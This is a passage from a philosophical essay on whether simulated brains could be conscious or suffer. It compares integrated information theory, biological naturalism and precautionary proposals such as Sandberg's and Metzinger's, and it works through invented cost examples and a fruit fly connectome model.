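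In 2014 this was a conjecture about computers in general. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed a small case in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarises the example, in which a simple computer built from 117 logic gates simulates a system of four gates and does everything that system does. The four gates form a single complex with a positive Φ, while the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero. The computer contains some small complexes, but their structure bears no relation to that of the four gates. Findlay and colleagues argue that the result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does, and that a computer could possibly simulate the neurons in our brains without having our experience. Going from four gates to a whole brain is an extrapolation, though nothing in the example suggests that a larger simulation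 on the same kind of machine would match the original system's structure any better.

Matching the brain's internal steps wouldn't be enough to reproduce its experience either. In Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation, the model's states must follow one another as the brain's do. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presents three small networks that meet this standard with respect to each other, with the same outward behaviour and equivalent sequences of internal states. But the networks differ in how their parts affect each other, so they form different complexes with different causal structures, and the theory implies that their experiences differ.

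### The same model on different hardware

Integrated information theory does not require living matter for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Tononi and Koch likewise see no reason why a neuromorphic model of the brain, with physical circuits laid out like neurons, could not one day approach our level of consciousness, as long as it isn't software running on a digital computer.

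The Human Brain Project used two machines called neuromorphic, and integrated information theory may treat them differently. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, has analogue circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons, so each model neuron is a physical thing that acts on others. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, connects a very large number of small conventional processors that calculate the states of their neurons in software. Despite its brain-like network, SpiNNaker is therefore closer to the computers that Tononi and Koch have in mind. Which machine is the better candidate for experience remains a matter of judgement, because nobody can calculate Φ exactly for systems of this size.

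If the theory is right, an ethics committee assessing a simulation would have to consider the hardware as well as the model. A laboratory might run a model of a rat in pain first on a supercomputer and then on suitable neuromorphic hardware. The spikes and the simulated rat's behaviour could be the same in both runs, but only the second would raise a serious moral question. A cautious laboratory could avoid the problem by using only the supercomputer. A functionalist would consider this dangerous, since it would permit unlimited experiments on a being that might be suffering.

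### The unfolding argument

The main methodological objection to integrated information theory is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues put forward in 2019. It concerns networks with feedback, in which signals can return to the neurons that sent them. For a task of limited length, a larger network without feedback can replace such a network. Suppose three neurons influence each other for ten time steps. The replacement would have ten layers of three units, with the first layer doing what the neurons did at the first step, the second layer what they did at the second, and so on. Signals would travel only forwards, but the same inputs would lead to the same outputs. Tononi and Koch accept that this is possible and that the unfolded network would have a Φ of zero.

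Scientists learn about consciousness from what people say and do, such as pressing a button to report a flash. An unfolded copy of a person's brain would press the button at the same moments. According to the argument, if the copy's reports count as evidence of experience, they refute integrated information theory, which says that the copy has none. If they don't count, no experiment based on reports could show that the theory is right about the copy. Doerig and colleagues conclude that neither this theory nor any other that ties consciousness to causal structure in this way can explain consciousness.

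Defenders of the theory reply that a healthy adult's reports have support that the copy's reports lack. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), they object that the argument doesn't allow first-person experience to validate such reports. I know that I see a flash when I say so, and I have good reason to think that other people are like me. Researchers can test the theory on people first, then extend it to stranger systems. We often accept what a well-tested theory implies about things we can't observe. Tononi and Koch give the example of black holes, which physicists predicted before they could detect them.

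This reply makes it reasonable to test the theory on human beings, but it gives less support to what the theory implies about simulations. In people, high Φ and the functional organization of a conscious brain occur together and fade together under anaesthesia. Only something like a simulation would have that organization without high Φ, so tests on people can't show which of the two matters. Astronomers could eventually observe the effects of black holes, but it is hard to see what anyone could observe in a computer whose every report is the same whether or not it feels anything. Functionalists have the same difficulty in showing that the simulation does feel something, so the unfolding argument doesn't strengthen their case, although it weakens their opponents'.

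*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) bases a different argument against the theory on the gradual replacement of neurons. If each new part were a conventional processor, the patient's main complex would presumably break up at some stage while he went on describing his headache. Chalmers thought a sudden loss of experience implausible, but Tononi and Koch accept something similar. They predict that if one slowly reduced communication between the two halves of a brain, a tiny further reduction would at some point split one mind into two. Someone who accepts this prediction has little reason to be troubled by a sudden change in the replacement case.

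### Life, metabolism and the simulated storm

Biological naturalists would object to the neuromorphic brain as well. In his 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth uses the term for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His argument begins with predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting wrong guesses. When the signals come from inside the body, the guesses serve mainly to regulate the body. For example, the brain has to raise blood pressure briefly as a person stands up, in time to prevent a faint. Seth thinks that emotions are part of this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

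The regulation also happens within each neuron, which has to keep itself alive by taking in energy, repairing its parts and maintaining the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Biologists call a system that continually produces itself autopoietic. A computer, by contrast, doesn't rebuild its own chips. Seth argues that what a living cell does can't be separated from what it is, so there may be no program that one could extract from the brain and run somewhere else.

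Seth says that these considerations make functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it. I find his step from the purpose of experience to its requirements the least secure. Hunger presumably evolved because it keeps animals fed, but it doesn't follow that only something that can starve could feel hungry. Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, warns that many links between consciousness and biology, such as the discovery that human consciousness depends on the brain and not the heart, have no bearing on whether a machine could be conscious. Seth would need to show that metabolism is necessary for experience, and not just that it shaped the experiences animals have. His account does give a reason to doubt that a simulated patch of cortex could suffer. If pain and pleasure come from keeping a body alive, a patch without a body might lack them even if it had other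 experiences.

Like Searle before him, Seth also compares a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet, however detailed it is.

One objection to the storm analogy is that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth rightly answers that this assumes simulated people can feel things, which is the question at issue. But using the analogy to prove that a simulated brain feels nothing assumes that they cannot. Some simulations do reproduce the real thing. A simulated calculator really adds, and Seth accepts that computers really play chess, because chess is a matter of what the players do. We know that a simulated storm is not a real one because water is part of the definition of a storm. Pain has no agreed definition of this sort, and claiming that it is like a storm rather than like chess amounts to claiming that functionalism is false.

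The analogy assumes what it is meant to prove when it is used as an argument against experience in simulations. Seth mostly uses it to support a weaker conclusion, that simulating a brain would be guaranteed to produce experience only if computation is enough for experience. That conclusion is correct and is a useful answer to anyone who thinks experience must appear once a model becomes detailed enough.

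### Detail below the level of the neuron

In his 2022 assessment of emulation, Mandelbaum raises doubts about the level of detail that experience might require. A signal in the brain travels along the axon electrically, usually crosses the synapse chemically, and becomes electrical again on the other side. Chomanski quotes Mandelbaum's suggestion that this switching between electrical and chemical signals may be what gives rise to consciousness. If so, an emulation that copied every neuron's firing but replaced the chemistry with a simple rule would leave out the process that produces consciousness. Chomanski concludes that an emulation would need much finer detail than its supporters suppose, perhaps below the level of the neuron.

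Seth's article gives examples of biological details that might make a brain hard to replace or simulate. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain but passes freely through cell membranes instead of keeping to synapses, so an artificial replacement for the brain would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. According to another study that Seth cites, neurons may fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A model that included only the signals between neurons would leave out the reason for those spikes.

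Mandelbaum's suggestion has two possible readings. The first is that perhaps the pattern of chemical events is what matters. A simulation could then include it by tracking the concentration of each substance or, in the worst case, individual molecules, and the obstacle would be the amount of scanning and computing required. The second is that real electricity and real chemicals may be necessary. Extra detail would then not help, because a simulation of every molecule in the brain would still contain no neurotransmitter. Mandelbaum's remark that our specific neural hardware may be essential suggests the second reading, but Chomanski's talk of finer detail fits the first. The difference matters to laboratories because only the first reading gives them more reason to worry as their models improve.

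Supporters of emulation can reply to the first reading that chemistry may matter only through its effect on firing. If a simple rule predicts when the next neuron will fire, a functionalist has no obvious reason to require the molecules as well. The cerebellum is a difficulty for both readings, because its neurons also exchange electrical and chemical signals, yet it appears to contribute almost nothing to consciousness. The exchange therefore can't be sufficient by itself, though it might still be necessary. It remains possible that experience depends on the change of format, but there is no direct evidence for this at present.

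### What follows if the sceptics are probably right

None of these four arguments proves that a simulated brain would feel nothing, but someone could reasonably find that conclusion probable. The arguments are not all independent, however. Searle, Seth and the hardware reading of Mandelbaum all depend on the idea that biology, or something very like it, has powers that a program lacks, so all three fail if that idea is wrong.

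A laboratory director might think it 60 per cent likely that experience requires living tissue, 15 per cent likely that integrated information theory is right, and 25 per cent likely that the right functional organization is enough. She would then give a faithful emulation about a 25 per cent chance of experience on an ordinary supercomputer, and about 40 per cent on neuromorphic hardware with the causal structure of a brain. If she also thought it 50 per cent likely that the supercomputer version left out some chemistry that mattered to function, its chance would fall to about one in eight. These numbers are invented, and her estimates for present models would be much lower. But the example shows that someone can be fairly confident that an emulation feels nothing and still have reason to worry, just as a vet who thought there was one chance in eight that an anaesthetic had failed wouldn't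 begin to cut.

The director might reply that her alternative is an experiment on a live rat, which almost certainly can feel pain. For a single experiment, this is a strong reason to prefer the emulation. But a simulation is easy to repeat. If there is a one-in-eight chance that the emulation has a rat's capacity for pain, and she runs the same painful injury a thousand times, the expected number of painful injuries is 125, compared with one for the live rat. Whether the emulation is the kinder choice depends on how many runs she needs and how many rats they would replace.

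Her calculation counts every run as a separate harm, and some writers doubt that copies should count separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that minds which can be copied may differ in moral status from minds which can't. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) treats it as an unsolved scientific question whether anyone could scan, copy and predict a human brain. *AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) goes much further and claims that software can never have moral status, partly because people can copy and reset it. Being able to restore a mind from a backup could well change what is wrong with deleting it, but it is less clear why that should excuse hurting it. If an anaesthetic fails during an operation, the patient is in pain even if a drug later removes the memory.

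Wrongly believing that a machine is conscious can also cause harm. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, warns that if people give rights to machines that only seem conscious, they may be unable to turn them off even when the machines act against human interests. With brain simulation, the mistake could also harm the person being simulated. Suppose a dying woman lets a laboratory destroy her brain to scan it, because she expects to wake up as an emulation. If Seth is right, the emulation would feel nothing, even if it thanked the staff, recognised her children and described its relief. She would have given up the rest of her life for nothing, and her family might never find out.

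## The view that uncertainty calls for precaution or a ban

Researchers who think a simulated brain might feel pain have to decide how to run it, even if they can't say how likely pain is. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger agree that nobody yet knows whether software can suffer, but they propose different responses. Sandberg would let the research continue, provided that researchers treat an emulated animal as they would treat the animal itself. Metzinger would stop all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, initially until 2050.

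### Treating the copy like the original

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. His principle of assuming the most is that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system", as quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, and that researchers should treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse or person would get the care due to a real one. A researcher who thinks functionalism is probably false can still follow this rule, because it governs how researchers act and doesn't require them to believe that the emulation has those properties.

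The case for the rule is that treating a feeling emulation as a mere program may mean torturing it, which is much worse than wasting some time and money by treating an unfeeling program like a mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg calls this a "better safe than sorry" strategy, and he doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer.

Sandberg's main example, reported in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, is pinching a rat's tail. A real rat squeals and runs away, and animal research regulations are strict about such treatment. He then imagines a researcher who puts on virtual reality gloves and pinches an emulated rat in a simulated cage. Sandberg argues against assuming that this hurts nobody because the rat is only software. We have only ever been flesh and blood, he says, so having no experience of software suffering is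 poor evidence that it is impossible.

Sandberg applies the rule to laboratory animals first because researchers will probably emulate animals before people. Animal brains are smaller and easier to obtain, and laboratories already limit how much pain an experiment may cause. A mouse also can't tell anyone how it feels, whereas he hopes that a human emulation could at least answer when asked whether it was conscious and in pain.

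The rule holds only "absent countervailing evidence". Sandberg gave Ars Technica two examples of such evidence. If the electrical activity inside the emulation looked nothing like the real animal's, the copy would be a poor one. If the emulation were in something like an epileptic seizure, it would probably not be conscious either, though he finds that case closer to worrying. Both examples concern whether the copy works like the original. Neither helps a biological naturalist, who thinks even a perfect copy would feel nothing but can't prove this with a recording. A closer copy will supply less countervailing evidence, so a laboratory can't escape the rule by building a better emulation.

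### Painkillers, living conditions and death

Sandberg suggests preventing pain in an emulated animal by giving it virtual painkillers or by leaving the pain systems out of the model. A real painkiller spreads through the body, has side effects and wears off. In an emulation, programmers could find the signals that correspond to pain and block them, which Sandberg thinks might work far better than any drug.

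Leaving the pain systems out of a simulation is safer than using virtual painkillers in one respect, because it does not depend on researchers remembering to switch the painkillers on. But the simulation is then no longer a full copy of the animal. Pain affects how an animal moves, sleeps and learns. A rat that felt no pain might put its weight on a broken leg, which could make a simulation of its recovery inaccurate. Virtual painkillers have the same drawback while they are on, but researchers can switch them off.

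Ars Technica points out that the proposal also assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. An emulated rat without pain signals could still be terrified of the glove. Sandberg's wider list of problems includes monotonous surroundings, so a laboratory that followed his rule would also have to consider the rat's conditions between experiments. If an emulated rat feels anything, it might need bedding and company as a real rat does, and the laboratory would then have to simulate a tolerable environment as well as a brain. Sandberg is also agnostic about whether a being needs experience to have moral status, so even a successful painkiller would not resolve the ethical question for him.

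The speed of a simulation affects how much harm neglect could do. Ars Technica mentions that software brains could run a million times faster than ours. An emulation left running at that speed for an hour would simulate about 114 years. The supercomputer model of 2013, which ran 2,400 times slower than real time, would simulate 1.5 seconds in the same hour. If these systems felt anything, a laboratory would have to measure their suffering in simulated time.

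Death is harder to compare. Live Science quotes Sandberg's view that death is bad for several connected reasons: it may involve suffering, and it irreversibly ends experience and identity. These happen together when a laboratory kills a live mouse, but they can happen separately in an emulation. Pausing an emulated mouse stops its experience, but if the researcher later resumes the program, the mouse continues from the same moment and has lost nothing it could notice. If she never resumes it, the pause is hard to distinguish from killing. If she deletes it and restores last week's backup, a mouse survives without its memories of the week. Sandberg calls such cases "partial deaths" and thinks they may not be as bad as ordinary ones.

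If two copies of an emulated mouse have run separately for a month, deleting one ends a mouse with a month of experiences that the other never had. If the copies are identical when one is deleted, it is unclear whether anyone has died. Philosophers disagree about whether two brains in exactly the same state contain two streams of experience or one. BioEdge asks whether repeatedly deleting copies would fail to respect the emulation's dignity even if an identical copy survived.

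Sandberg thinks human emulation raises ethical problems before the program runs. Scanning would probably destroy the original brain, which makes it comparable to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Early scans might also be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers would have a duty to look after. It might be wrong to switch them off, and Sandberg is unsure whether researchers could store them while trying to make better versions. He leaves open whether a human emulation could volunteer for a lethal experiment if a backup would take its place. With animals, a cautious laboratory can save the final state of an emulated mouse instead of deleting it, and so postpone deciding whether deletion would be a death.

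### A replacement that may repeat the harm

Much of the moral appeal of emulated animals comes from the hope that they will replace live ones. In the talk *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) calls a perfect software copy the ideal laboratory animal. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the "Three Rs" that British researchers must already follow when they experiment on animals. One of these is replacement, which means using other methods where possible, and an accurate emulation looks like the best possible replacement.

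A simulation can replace an animal only if it responds as the animal would, and this resemblance is also the reason to suspect that it feels what the animal would feel. Under the principle of assuming the most, an emulated rat in pain counts as a rat in pain, so replacing a live rat with an emulated one is not in itself an ethical improvement. Any improvement has to come from what a laboratory can do only for an emulation, such as blocking its pain completely or stopping an experiment instantly.

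*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024), a book about beings that may or may not be able to feel, also argues that experiments on emulated animals might spare living ones, but that if the emulations can suffer, unlimited experiments could cause an explosion of suffering. Birch doubts it will be easy to persuade anyone of this danger, since a virtual mouse can't speak up for itself and people have casually dismissed the possibility of sentience in insects for decades.

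The problem arises when an animal experiment needs a working brain, as in research on pain, fear or depression. In these studies, the unpleasant state is often what the researchers want to examine. Testing whether a drug disturbs the heartbeat, by contrast, may need only a simulated heart, which is no cause for worry under any of the theories in dispute.

Emulation may also use many animals before it saves any. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg said that researchers can't replace animal tests until they have accurate simulations, and that developing these will probably require animal tests. Blue Brain's measurements, for example, came from slices of rat brain. If a hypothetical project used 2,000 rats and then spared 100 a year, it would take 20 years to break even, and longer if the emulated rats also counted.

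### How small a model deserves concern

Sandberg has singled out one existing model as a worry, a tiny one that Rodney Cotterill, a biophysicist at the Technical University of Denmark, described in 2003. In *CyberChild*, Cotterill set out to use computer simulation to search for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies experience. His model follows the known circuitry of the mammalian nervous system, but it represents groups of neurons as units that are either on or off. It has hearing and touch, and it controls muscles for making sounds, feeding and emptying the bladder. Cotterill chose these because they matter in the earliest stages of human life.

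CyberChild has only 21 neurons in each brain region. Spaun, a model from the University of Waterloo that can perform non-trivial tasks, has 2.5 million neurons. A 2009 simulation of generic cortex had 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses and produced some of the rhythms of a real brain, but it had no body to keep fed. Sandberg still considers CyberChild more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, because its small network joins many brain regions into a complex whole.

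The principle of assuming the most is hard to apply to CyberChild because it isn't a copy of any particular child. If we took a human infant as the original, the rule would give a simulation with 21 neurons per region the same protection as a baby. Sandberg's exception prevents this, because the activity of so few on-off units can't look much like the activity of an infant's brain. He told Live Science that he once switched off his office computer for the evening and wondered whether he had killed the neural network running on it. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolic networks of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked. He also told Ars Technica that no simulation of the time worried him. His concern about CyberChild therefore makes most sense as a concern about the kind of project it was.

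The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and Birch thinks the evidence doesn't yet justify precautions even for the living worm. If CyberChild had 30 regions (an invented figure), it would have 630 neurons, but each would do far less than one of the worm's. This comparison suggests that CyberChild doesn't need precautions either. But Birch also warns against using brain size as a marker of sentience, and Cotterill's aim deserves attention whatever the model's size. If a larger version had become conscious, it would have been an infant that could cry, feed and empty its bladder, but do almost nothing else. The time to ask whether such a being should exist is before someone enlarges the model, when the design is still easy to change.

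### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A laboratory plans 5,000 runs of a simulated operation on a rat's paw, to study how the animal relearns to grip. Its staff think there is a 2 per cent chance that the emulation can feel pain as a rat does. The expected harm is

probability of sentience × number of painful runs = 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 painful operations.

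To decide how much to spend on preventing this, the staff look at what they already spend on pain relief for live rats, which is 30 euros per animal. If an emulated rat's pain matters as much as a live rat's, they should be willing to spend up to 3,000 euros on the emulation. A programmer can block the pain signals in two days for 1,000 euros. Even if the block has only an even chance of removing the suffering, it would prevent an expected 50 painful operations, worth 1,500 euros at the laboratory's own rate. People who are 98 per cent sure that the emulation feels nothing should therefore still pay for the block.

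Suppose that the same laboratory wants to study chronic pain. Blocking the signals would remove what it is trying to study, so this precaution would make the experiment impossible. Replacing the emulation with 200 live rats, which almost certainly do feel pain, would increase the expected harm from 100 painful injuries to about 200. The live rats would be the lesser expected harm only if the chance of sentience were above 4 per cent (200 ÷ 5,000). The staff could also ask whether they need 5,000 runs, since 500 would reduce the expected harm to 10.

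For a small patch of simulated cortex, the staff might put the chance that a run is as bad as a painful operation at one in a million. The expected harm from five thousand runs would then equal 0.005 painful operations. If preventing one such operation is worth 30 euros, preventing this harm would be worth 15 cents.

Under Sandberg's principle, researchers would treat an emulation like the animal without first discounting for the chance that it feels nothing. On a strict reading, the laboratory would count 5,000 painful operations instead of the 100 in the calculation, and would spend up to 150,000 euros to prevent them. The difference has no practical effect when pain relief costs 1,000 euros, but it could decide whether a study of chronic pain takes place. The principle is therefore most convincing as a rule for cheap precautions, and needs more support when following it would mean returning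 to experiments on live animals.

### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness, or indirectly and knowingly risks it. He argues that we should never risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, least of all when the increase could be dramatic and irrevocable, as it could be with artificial consciousness. He calls this risk "incalculable" because we have neither a good theory of consciousness nor a good theory of suffering that applies to all kinds of hardware, and he concludes that it is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size. Governments could lift the ban earlier or extend it as understanding improves.

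He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in experiences that a being would avoid if it could. In his view, one such explosion already happened when evolution produced huge numbers of animals that could suffer. A second could be larger, because conscious machines might one day far outnumber human beings. He estimates that at most a few million people, including regulators, researchers and philosophers, would be directly responsible for it, and that many of them are already alive.

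Metzinger combines the ban with a research programme to reduce our ignorance. As a start, he proposes four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a pain as its own.
- This self-model includes states with a negative value, which the being wants to end.
- The self-model is "transparent". The being can't experience it as a model, just as someone looking through a clean window doesn't see the glass, so the pain seems simply real.

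If each of Metzinger's four conditions is necessary for suffering, engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of them, though he doesn't claim that meeting all four is enough for it. Sandberg's virtual painkillers would block the third. A simulated general anaesthetic would block the first, and a laboratory could use one wherever it would anaesthetise a live rat. For the fourth, Metzinger quotes Agarwal and Edelman's suggestion that a machine that experienced its pain as a mere representation might still avoid damage without suffering, though the extra computation could make it less efficient. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether anything could serve the function of pain without the suffering. Agarwal and Edelman's method suits a robot designed from scratch better than a brain emulation, because a faithful copy of a rat has whatever self-model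 the rat has, and rebuilding that self-model would make the copy unfaithful.

Sander Beckers and John Basl have also argued that building conscious machines is ethically hazardous. Chomanski summarises their arguments and Metzinger's as a warning that engineers might cause enormous suffering by mistake. Because they can't tell when a system becomes conscious or what its experience is like, they might not notice the suffering and so would not know to stop. This is a reason to doubt that trial and error would be enough. Engineers can learn from a bridge that collapses, but a simulation could be in agony and still produce usable data. Basl nevertheless recommends more modest measures than a ban. Chomanski adds that even an emulation that never suffered would be at the mercy of whoever ran it.

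Birch objects to the word "knowingly" in Metzinger's proposal. People can only knowingly take a risk they believe in, he argues, and most AI researchers don't believe they are risking the creation of sentience. He compares them to a drunk driver who thinks he is driving safely but is still reckless. Under such a ban, researchers could comply by not considering whether their brain simulations might feel anything. The ban would probably have stopped Cotterill, who was looking for consciousness in a model with 21 neurons per region, but not a team that built a far more faithful brain while sincerely believing that simulations feel nothing. Sandberg fears that modellers adopt this belief by default.

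If Metzinger dropped the word, he would have to say which research is dangerous, and Birch argues that our ignorance about sentience makes this very difficult for AI in general. It is easier for brain simulation, where Birch mentions one possible line, a ban on neuron-by-neuron emulation of any animal that we have good reason to think sentient. He sees little commercial value in such emulations, so industry would lose little. The ban would instead harm neuroscience and the live animals that emulations might have replaced. Under Metzinger's argument, people may risk more suffering if they have very good reasons, and sparing a large number of rats could be one.

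Another difficulty, which Metzinger himself acknowledges, is that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first creates it. For example, someone who wants to test which of the four conditions a simulated rat meets may have to build one that meets them.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the proposal as unsound and says it rests on a category error. The paper describes the feared outcome as an explosion of "human-like suffering". But Metzinger's argument doesn't require the suffering to be human-like. He thinks pain in machines could be completely alien to us, and gives this as one reason we might not recognise it.

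### Small probabilities and proportionate precautions

Some opponents of precaution say that if the slightest chance of suffering justified a ban, we could run almost no programs, because nobody can prove that even a pocket calculator feels nothing.

Sandberg's principle avoids the most extreme version of this objection because it applies only to emulations. A calculator isn't a copy of an animal, so it has no original whose mental properties one could assume it shares. But unless there is countervailing evidence, the principle treats an emulation with a one-in-a-million chance of sentience the same as one with a 90 per cent chance.

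The objection is more serious for Metzinger, who sets no limit on how many machines might one day suffer. Suppose a program has a one-in-a-trillion chance of feeling pain, and people will eventually run it a quadrillion times. The expected number of painful runs is 1,000. With enough future runs, any probability above zero would justify a ban. The same arithmetic would also justify lifting the ban, since emulation research has some tiny chance of leading to a discovery that spares a quadrillion animals. Metzinger can fairly reply that he is talking about an unknown probability, not a tiny one. But an unknown probability may turn out to be tiny, so he needs some positive reason to take the risk seriously. Brain emulation provides one, since the copy would share the organization of an animal that can suffer.

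Birch builds this requirement into his own framework by asking whether a system is a "sentience candidate", not just whether its chance of sentience is above zero. A system is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify the risks and design precautions. A system that falls short may still be an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly change that judgment and human activity affects the system in ways that might matter, but the calculator doesn't meet this standard either.

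Birch applies the test to emulated animals. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, he imagined researchers moving on from OpenWorm, which aims to emulate the nervous system of *C. elegans*, to emulating a fly and then a mouse. In his book, he argues that a perfect emulation of the worm would not be a sentience candidate, because the worm itself is only an investigation priority. But adult insects, fish and mice are candidates. If a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of one of them behaved in the ways that made us take the animal's sentience seriously, Birch thinks we would have to regard the emulation as a candidate too. He accepts that sentience might depend on smaller-scale processes that a simulation could omit without changing the behaviour, but thinks we should not rely on that possibility.

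Being a candidate doesn't entitle a system to every possible protection. The precautions have to be proportionate, and Birch proposes that a citizens' assembly should judge this by four tests. In the case of virtual painkillers for an emulated rat, its members would ask:

- **Permissibility in principle.** Is there anything about the measure that would make it wrong in itself?
- **Adequacy.** Would it reduce the risk of suffering enough?
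- **Reasonable necessity.** Could some other acceptable measure reduce the risk enough while doing less harm?
- **Consistency.** Does it fit with how we treat comparable risks, such as the risk of pain in a live rat?

In the invented example, blocking pain during the paw operation would probably pass, since it adds little burden and resembles what the laboratory already does for its live rats. A ban on all emulated rats might fail the third test if painkillers and a limit on runs were enough. Birch thinks a moratorium is probably the safest way to remove the risk and wants people to debate it, but he leans towards letting research continue under licences and a code of practice. He also thinks regulation should come before the technology, so the absence of any sentient emulation today would not be a reason to delay it.

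The framework answers the objection that precaution would forbid everything, but it depends on judgements about which possibilities are realistic. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, reviewing Birch's book, describe a field with dubious methods and no known way to test for consciousness. A citizens' assembly can't remove that ignorance. Even so, some judgements are easier than others. The laboratory director who thought that experience probably requires living tissue still gave a faithful emulation at least a one-in-eight chance of having experience. It would be strange to call a chance that high unrealistic, but not a chance of one in a million.

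Birch and Sandberg would differ most in practice over flies. Ars Technica notes that even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates, so Sandberg's rule, which would give an emulated fly the same protection as a living one, would usually give it almost none. Birch makes a similar criticism of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who proposes that AI systems that may be conscious should have the same legal protections as other sentient beings. He points out that where the law gives laboratory rats no protection, equal treatment would give an artificial system none either. Birch regards adult insects as sentience candidates, so he would have researchers consider precautions for both the fly and a faithful emulation of it, well before anyone emulated a mouse.

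## The view that today's simulations are too crude to raise the question

People who build brain simulations often stress how much is missing from them. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on a 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex, told GeekWire that being able to run such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who thinks researchers can match the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

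Neither man was talking about experience, but their remarks support the view that it is too early to worry about what a simulation feels, even if a perfect emulation might feel something. A good argument for this view is that a person in dreamless sleep feels nothing, despite having the same neurons and almost the same synapses as when awake. The brain's activity has changed, partly because of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how large groups of neurons respond. A model that copies the wiring but omits the neuromodulators therefore leaves out part of what distinguishes a waking brain from a sleeping one. If a complete living brain can be unconscious, a rough model of its wiring probably is too.

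Worrying too early also has drawbacks. Time that ethics committees spend on simulated neurons is taken from live rats, and unnecessary rules could delay research on epilepsy or dementia.

The argument's strength depends on what a given model contains. The fruit fly is a useful test because Birch regards adult insects as sentience candidates and because researchers have now simulated nearly every neuron in a fly's central brain.

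### The fruit fly model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used FlyWire, a connectome that other researchers had traced from electron microscope images of one adult fly. It contains more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The model has 127,400 neurons, all of them point neurons of a simple type called leaky integrate-and-fire. Three rules describe how signals change the voltage of each one:

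dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ each time neuron j fires

The symbols have the following meanings:

- vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, and V_rest is its resting value, −52 millivolts.
- gᵢ is the input acting on neuron i at that moment, in millivolts.
- T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage responds to input.
- τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades.
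- wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. It equals the number of synapses between them times 0.275 millivolts, with a minus sign if neuron j is inhibitory.

A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. The voltage then returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The signal takes effect in the neurons it connects to 1.8 milliseconds after the neuron fires.

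If a resting neuron receives signals through 162 excitatory synapses at the same moment, its input g jumps from zero to 162 × 0.275 = 44.55 millivolts. Although the voltage has to rise by only 7 millivolts for the neuron to fire, the input raises it gradually. In the first tenth of a millisecond, the voltage rises by 44.55 ÷ 20 × 0.1, or about 0.22 millivolts. Meanwhile the input is fading, and the voltage soon begins to leak away. Solving the two equations together gives a peak after about 9 milliseconds, when the voltage has risen by 0.1575 times the initial input, or 7.02 millivolts, which is just enough. With 161 synapses, the rise would be 6.97 millivolts and the neuron would not fire.

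If the input were held steady, 26 synapses would be enough, since 26 × 0.275 = 7.15. One neuron often has many synapses onto another, so neither figure is a number of neurons.

Nothing else happens to a neuron in this model. All 127,400 follow the same equations with the same constants and differ only in their connections. Blue Brain's cells, by contrast, have individual shapes and 13 kinds of ion channel. Shiu and colleagues took most of their constants from earlier research, but they set the 0.275 millivolts themselves so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps to extend the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds.

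The model's low activity supports the charge of crudeness better than the simplicity of its equations does. No neuron fires unless the researchers stimulate the network, whereas a living brain is always active. Even with the sugar-sensing neurons firing 200 times a second, the highest rate they tried, only 455 neurons became active, and more than 99.6 per cent stayed silent. Each run lasted one simulated second. If experience requires widespread activity, as brain recordings from sleeping and anaesthetised people suggest, these runs are poor candidates for it.

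### What the accuracy figures measure

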